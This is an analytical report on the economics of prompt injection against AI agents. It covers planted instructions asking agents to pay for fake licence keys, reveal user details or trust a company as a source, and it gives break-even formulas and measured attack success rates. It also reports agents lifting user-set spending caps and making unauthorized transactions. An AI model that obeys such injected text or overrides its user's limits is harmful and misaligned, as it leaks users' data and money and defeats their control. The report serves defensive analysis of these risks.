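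An advertisement is evidence that a seller expects customers, but the product may disappoint them. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes how buyers of chatbots built for criminals, such as WormGPT, found them technically weak, and most serious criminals went back to misusing ordinary commercial models. WormGPT still had more than 19,000 paying customers, whose payment details leaked in a breach. Sellers of injection tools could likewise make money even if no buyer ever robs an agent.

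### A fivefold rise in detections

Check Point Research also has figures from its own security products, which inspect the prompts that customers' AI systems receive. Between March and May 2026, the share of prompts flagged as long malicious prompts rose about fivefold, to nearly 1%, while the share flagged as short malicious prompts stayed about the same.

Long prompts often contain web pages, documents or the output of other tools, where an attacker would plant an indirect injection. But someone trying to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules can also write a long prompt, and the figures do not separate the two cases. Check Point Research therefore says only that the pattern is consistent with indirect injection becoming a practical threat.

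These figures are valuable because they are the only ones here from AI systems in everyday use, but they count detections, not thefts. Some could be false alarms, since the phrases used in attacks also appear in articles about them. Others could come from companies testing their own agents, or from harmless instructions that agents read on websites, like those Khodayari and colleagues found. A few new customers with unusual traffic, or a change to the detection software, could also affect a three-month trend. Check Point Research does not report what the prompts were meant to achieve or whether any succeeded.

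Its report makes the stronger claim that these attacks have gone from demonstrations to "routine use", citing Khodayari and colleagues and Forcepoint. These citations make the evidence look more plentiful than it is, because several companies base their warnings on the same pages. Khodayari and colleagues themselves conclude that injection through web pages is "not yet a dominant threat".

### When a company plants the text

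Legitimate businesses also plant instructions. Check Point Research reports that Microsoft found 50 cases from 31 companies involving "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking a link produced a summary, but the link also contained an instruction for the AI to remember the company as a trusted source. Like the OpenClaw skill that recommended financial products for commission, this could influence the AI's later advice without anyone breaking into a system.

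The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud computing provider, when ordinary requests began to fail. Some of the error responses contained more than 7,000 characters of English text addressed to the agent. The text included requests for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the public internet address and the location of the project's code. It also included questions about the agent's model, task, instructions and available tools.

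On December 2, the company called this a security measure against suspected automated abuse. It said a high rate of requests from an agent had triggered the response, and promised to stop sending countermeasures in the form of prompts. The explanation is incomplete, because the developer later got the same response to a single request, as long as it carried the official tool's exact identifying text. Another user could not reproduce the problem. The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had handed over the information, and the company has not said whether it received any.

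The developer's agent received the text from a service it was already using, through the official tool. An agent has more reason to trust that source than a random website or a stranger's email. The requested information would also have been useful to a thief. Zenity's researchers relied on similar answers when they attacked their copy of McKinsey's agent. A criminal who broke into a cloud provider's systems could ask every agent using those systems the same questions.

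## How much adoption would make an injection campaign pay

The website that asked agents to buy a $3 license key is the closest thing so far to a business built on prompt injection. Whether such a page could make money depends on how many agents read it, how many of those can pay, and how often they do. The same questions apply to campaigns against company mail or code repositories, so one formula can cover them all.

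### The formula

An injection campaign has to earn back what the criminal spent preparing it, and it has to earn more than the criminal could have made doing something else. A phisher who gave up $10,000 a month to earn $2,000 from agents would be $8,000 a month worse off.

An exposure brings in money only if the agent has the necessary authority and follows the instruction, and the criminal may then keep only part of the proceeds. Multiplying these factors by the value of a success gives the average takings per exposure. Subtracting the cost of an exposure leaves the average profit. The number of exposures the campaign needs, E*, is the total it has to earn divided by that profit:

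E* = (F + π) / (q·s·v·k − c)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the $3 page |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed cost of the campaign | $150 for one month |
| π | Profit given up elsewhere | $0, then $10,000 |
| q | Share of agents with the needed authority | Unknown; 1% as an example |
| s | Success rate among those agents | 4/26, or 15.4% |
| v | Value of one success | $3 |
| k | Share kept after reversals and laundering | 1 |
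| c | Cost of one exposure | $0 |

This model is new, and nobody has checked it against criminals' accounts. It uses O'Donnell's idea that attackers compare targets and Herley's idea that most targets yield nothing.

Break-even adoption is E* divided by x, the number of exposures per agent in use before somebody fixes the flaw or removes the text. x is close to 1 for an email that every assistant reads on arrival and far lower for a web page that few agents open. A faster fix lowers x, so the campaign needs more agents to break even. If the average exposure costs the attacker more than it brings in, the campaign loses money however many agents are in use.

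### The $3 page

The cheapest injection tools that Proofpoint found on sale cost about $150 a month. That is a reasonable guess at the page's fixed cost, though its operator may have spent less. If 1% of the agents that open the page can pay, each exposure is worth slightly less than half a cent, so the page needs 32,500 exposures to cover its costs. In general it needs 325/q exposures, where q is the share of agents that can pay, so 3,250 would be enough if q were 10%.

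Covering $150 is a low threshold. A criminal who could make $10,000 a month from phishing would need about 2.2 million exposures a month to earn as much from injection.

Suppose one coding agent in 1,000 opens the page within a month, which seems generous for the documentation of a library that doesn't exist. The campaign would then need 32.5 million agents to cover its costs and 2.2 billion to match the phishing. Codex had about 20 million weekly users in August, too few for either. An email campaign needs far fewer agents. Anthropic points out in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it. If each agent reads the message once, 32,500 agents are enough to cover the costs.

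Asking for more money lowers the number of exposures a campaign needs to break even, but only as an average over many campaigns. At $5,000 per success, with everything else unchanged, that number is about 20. A criminal who got exactly 20 exposures would have a 3% chance of any success, and would need about 1,950 for a 95% chance.

The other values would also change, because far fewer agents can send $5,000 without approval than can send $3, and far more owners would dispute the larger payment. If one agent in 10,000 could send the money and the thief kept a tenth of it, the break-even point would rise back to 19,500 exposures.

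The success rate of 4/26 is a share of models, not of agents in use. Zscaler also set no spending limit and instructed the agent to operate independently and choose its own tools. An agent with stricter instructions might have asked its user first.

### How often current models give in

Success rates in tests published in 2026 ranged from almost zero to nearly a third. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest test, a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which a criminal usually can't. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant.

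*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found a much higher average of 19.6%. Newer or more capable models were not always safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may look safe partly because it also fails at the attacker's task.

Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with that model, so the attacker's success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a higher attacker success rate, 2.87%, for another model in the family.

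The table puts these rates into the formula for the $3 page, still assuming that 1% of agents can pay.

| Test | Success rate | Exposures to cover $150 | Exposures to match $10,000 of other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | 15,900 | 1.1 million |
| *INFUSE* average | 19.6% | 25,500 | 1.7 million |
| Zscaler's test of the $3 page | 15.4% | 32,500 | 2.2 million |
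| Least resistant model in the competition | 8.5% | 58,800 | 4.0 million |
| OpenAI's test, before GPT-6 Astra | 3.77% | 133,000 | 9.0 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 174,000 | 11.8 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | 1.0 million | 67.7 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 2.4 million | 161 million |

The table shows how much a campaign's profitability depends on s. It doesn't rank the models, because the rates come from different attacks. The $3 page could conceivably cover its costs against the models near the top of the table, but it would have no realistic chance against GPT-6 Astra.

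Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 would come below the last row. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, though the true rate may still be above zero. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Averages also understate what a criminal could do by practising attacks in private and sending only the best one. In the competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44 to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely succeeded against strong ones. A criminal who beat one of the most resistant models would therefore have an attack that worked on much of the market.

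Software can search for working injections. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found one against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Criminals don't have GPT-Red, and OpenAI uses it to train newer models to resist injections. Still, the gap suggests that results from human testers can make a model look safer than it is.

Finding an attack that works is also cheap. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut attack success rates on the open model Qwen3.6-27B about tenfold. The method also raised the average cost of finding a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, not counting failed searches. For a campaign with a fixed cost of $150, the extra $29 raises the break-even point by only 19%, while the tenfold fall in the success rate raises it tenfold. The higher search cost would matter much more to someone who had to find a new attack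 for every victim.

The attacks that still worked on the hardened model usually presented the unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task, as the $3 page does. In 75 of 140 such cases on one benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user would have had less reason to suspect anything.

### How many agents can pay without approval

There seems to be no public count of agents that can pay without approval, so the 1% is an assumption. Remarks by Visa's chief executive suggest such agents are still rare among shoppers.

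Small sums are normal on x402, the stablecoin protocol for software that buys from other software. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* repeats Coinbase's claim of 590,000 buyers. In *Who's actually paying*, an analysis from the blockchain company TRM Labs, Hodge counts about $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025. If both figures are right, the average buyer has spent about $89 in total.

Adoption could rise without any new users. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* suggests that monthly transactions, adjusted for tests and self-dealing, could grow from 2.89 million to between 10 and 30 million. The growth would come mainly from users who approve a budget and a list of payees once, then let the agent make thousands of payments. Because these users don't approve each payment, an injected instruction could succeed within the budget, though the list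 of payees would do more than the budget to stop a thief.

An agent that is supposed to ask for approval may also fail to do so. OpenAI's confirmation policy tells its agents when to stop for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In tests with confusing instructions and permissions, but no attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol produced unauthorized transactions 38.0% of the time without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%. OpenAI made these tests difficult on purpose, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. But the policy is text that a model has to follow, so some agents that nominally need approval should count towards q.

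Likewise, a spending cap that the agent can change does not reliably limit v. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps. Google's AP2 avoids this problem by having the company that holds the card details check the limit.

### The kinds of agent compared

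The table lists only agents that an attacker could plausibly reach with planted text. The last column gives what seems to be the main obstacle to a profitable campaign.

| Agents | Number in use | Authority | Value of one success | Can the victim reverse it? | Time to fix a flaw | Criminal use seen | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | Over 30 million paid Copilot seats | Read an employee's mail and shared files | Usually a fragment of text; sometimes a login worth hundreds of dollars | Passwords yes, copied data no | Two to five months | Hidden text in phishing emails | Low value of most successes |
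| Business agents that act on messages | 3 million created with Microsoft's tools in a year; over 3,000 found exposed | Look up customer records, send replies | Customer records, sometimes a login | Passwords yes, copied data no | Six weeks to two months | Thefts from Drift, without injection | Number that outsiders can find and use |
| Coding agents in public workflows | About 34,000 workflow files | Read keys, sometimes publish software | About $47 for an AI key, more for a publishing token | Keys can be revoked | 30 minutes after Cline's flaw became public, 39 days after the private report | One tampered release, no known profit | Low value of most keys |
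| Personal agents | No count; 247,000 GitHub stars for OpenClaw | Use files, accounts and wallets | Up to the contents of a wallet | Not for cryptocurrency | Days for many malicious skills | Mass malware; two skills that misused the agent itself | Competition from ordinary malware |
| Browser agents | Over 3 million for Claude for Chrome | Use logged-in accounts | Depends on the account | Depends on the account | Over seven weeks in one case | None known | Getting the agent to read the text |
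| Shopping agents that pay by card | $20 million in orders through Stripe over one holiday weekend | Buy within a limit | About $28 for one steered sale of shoes | Usually, through a dispute | Unknown | Hidden text selling $45 shoes, no known sales to agents | Refunds and few orders |
| Agents with stablecoin wallets | 590,000 buyers, according to Coinbase | Pay without approval | 14 cents if diverting an average payment | Usually not | Unknown | The $3 page asks for cryptocurrency; no confirmed payment by an agent | Tiny payments |

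Microsoft has sold over 30 million Copilot seats, far more than an injection campaign would need to reach under fairly cautious assumptions. Suppose an injection works once in 100 exposures, and one success in 100 yields a login that sells for $500. A success is then worth $5 on average, and matching $10,000 of phishing income takes 203,000 exposures. If 2% of the recipients not yet exposed bring up the email in Copilot each day, the attacker needs to reach about 3.5 million users if Microsoft fixes the flaw in three days, but only 213,000 if the fix takes 150 days.

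If only one success in 10,000 yielded a usable login and the fix took three days, the attacker would have to reach about 345 million users in that time, more than ten times the number of seats. Whether the campaign is possible therefore depends on the value of what the attacker obtains from an assistant, and the speed of the fix changes the number of users required about 16-fold.

A victim's losses are a poor guide to what an attacker gains. Cross cites an IBM estimate of $5.89 million for the average breach caused by prompt injection. The cost of a breach normally includes investigation, repairs and lost business, none of which goes to the attacker.

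For business agents, the small number of known targets is a bigger problem. If a criminal attacked all 3,000 exposed agents that Zenity found and 1% of the attacks worked, each of the 30 successes would have to bring in about $340 to match the phishing. Stolen logins sell for that much, but many hijacked agents would yield no logins.

On paper, coding workflows are the most promising target for an injection campaign. Fendley and colleagues' program could hijack about one workflow in 27, at a cost of 62 cents for each workflow it examined. If each success yielded a key worth $47, a criminal would need to examine about 9,000 workflows to match $10,000 of other income, or about 5,800 if examining them were free. The researchers examined more than 112,000, which is more than enough. The $47 is the weakest part of this estimate because it depends on the thief selling $1,000 worth of usage before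 the owner notices. If keys brought in $16 on average, the expected takings per workflow would be less than the 62 cents spent examining it.

A thief who diverts x402 payments averaging 14 cents would need about 470,000 exposures to match the phishing, assuming every agent involved can pay and the success rate is 4/26. That is roughly one in six of the 2.89 million adjusted transactions in a month. At 30 million transactions a month, it would be one in 64. A thief who could empty the wallets would need far fewer exposures, but there seem to be no public figures for how much the wallets hold.

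An injection campaign against browser agents would need more valuable targets. For every 100,000 people who installed it, the rogue extension in the earlier example reached five agents that could act without approval. Each of those five would have to yield about $2,000 for the campaign to pay.

### Does adoption by itself bring mass campaigns?

An injection campaign should become profitable once enough agents are in use, because the attacker's takings rise with the number of agents while the cost of writing the injected text stays the same.

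Trading agents are the best example. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested false news reports on agents that trade shares. A language model can write such a report for less than a cent, and reaching more agents through the same feed costs the attacker nothing extra. In a simulation on past market data, each injection made an agent with $20,000 place orders for $16,000 to $17,000. The study estimates that an attacker who bought the shares first would make $10 per agent. At that rate, about 1,000 hijacked agents would match $10,000 of phishing income.

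Here v could rise with adoption. One agent's $16,000 order would hardly affect a large company's share price, but 1,000 agents would place $16 million in orders at the same time, which could move a small company's share price. The attacker's takings might then grow faster than the number of agents. But the researchers measured only the forced orders, not any profit, and brokers would have a record of who bought just before the false report.

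Elsewhere, adoption looks less important. By the rough estimates above, Copilot and public coding workflows already have enough users for a profitable campaign, yet nobody has reported one. The estimates may overstate the profit, or criminals may not have noticed the opportunity or may have better options. In any of these cases, another 10 million users might not change much.

More users don't help a thief if the new users' agents can't make payments. If the number of agents doubles but none of the new ones can pay, q halves and the number of targets stays the same.

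OpenClaw's popularity did attract attackers within weeks, but mostly with ordinary malware, so it is weak evidence of when injection itself would pay.

### Will criminals keep targeting people?

Proofpoint suggests that attackers have too little reason to change, which corresponds to a large π. In the $3 example, π raises the number of exposures needed from 32,500 to 2.2 million. Replacing the average model in *INFUSE* with Claude Opus 4.8 behind its safeguards has a smaller effect.

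AI is also making the older crimes more profitable, which raises π further. Proofpoint finds that criminals widely use language models in attacks on people, which lets them send more messages, faster and with more variation. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes a single thief who used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models to break into computer systems. The thief ran more than 100 attacks and compromised 27 organisations, according to *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

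If each attack needed one scan, 100 attacks would have cost about $2,500, or less than $100 for each organisation compromised. The reports don't give the thief's earnings, but the cards would have brought in $12,000 at two cents a record. Someone with these skills would have little reason to spend months collecting $3 payments. The criminal in this case used agents as tools, so growing use of agents can increase crime while making injection relatively less attractive.

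But π differs between criminals. A beginner with no phishing business gives up almost nothing by trying injection. If the beginner could otherwise make $500 a month, the $3 page would need about 141,000 exposures instead of 2.2 million. The first people to try injection for money may therefore be those with the least profitable alternatives, which would fit the small sums and crude methods seen so far.

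Phishers can also add hidden text for AI assistants to the emails they already send, as in the campaign that Barracuda found. If this takes $10 of extra work, and each exposure is worth about half a cent, as on the $3 page, about 2,200 exposures would repay it. Injection could therefore become common as a cheap addition to phishing even while adoption is far too low for a campaign against agents alone to pay.

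### Can resistance and central fixes keep up?

Better models raise the break-even point, and recent improvements have been large. On OpenAI's own test, the attacker's success rate fell 18-fold with GPT-6 Astra, about ten weeks after the GPT-5.6 system card came out. The improvement was roughly threefold on Gray Swan's test, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

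Over a similar period, paid Copilot seats doubled and Codex's weekly users grew about 33-fold, though the later Codex figure appears to include an office agent. An 18-fold fall in the success rate would more than offset Copilot's growth but not all of Codex's. A threefold fall would be far too small to offset Codex's growth.

The average attack success rate also falls more slowly than the rate for the best model, because many agents run on older or cheaper models. Suppose attacks succeed 0.21% of the time against nine agents in ten, and still succeed 3.77% of the time against the tenth, which runs an old model. The average is then 0.57%, less than a sevenfold improvement. Two thirds of the successful attacks hit the agents on the old model, so a criminal could target only those.

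Concentration helps defenders most when the vendor acts quickly, which Microsoft has yet to do with Copilot. Concentration also lets an attacker spread the fixed cost of a campaign over more victims, but this advantage is small when the fixed cost is only $150. For cheap campaigns, a single vendor with fast repairs should therefore be safer than many vendors with slow ones.

Safer models may also lead people to give agents more authority. In September, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. If q rises from 1% to 10% because users trust such agents to pay for things, that increase offsets a tenfold fall in s. If users also give them larger budgets, v rises too, and the campaign could become more profitable even though attacks fail more often.

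Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts on an email assistant failed. If the attempts had been independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. At that rate, the $3 page would need at least 10 million exposures to cover its costs. An attack worth $5,000 would need as few as 6,000 exposures if the same 1% of agents could carry it out. Willison accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.
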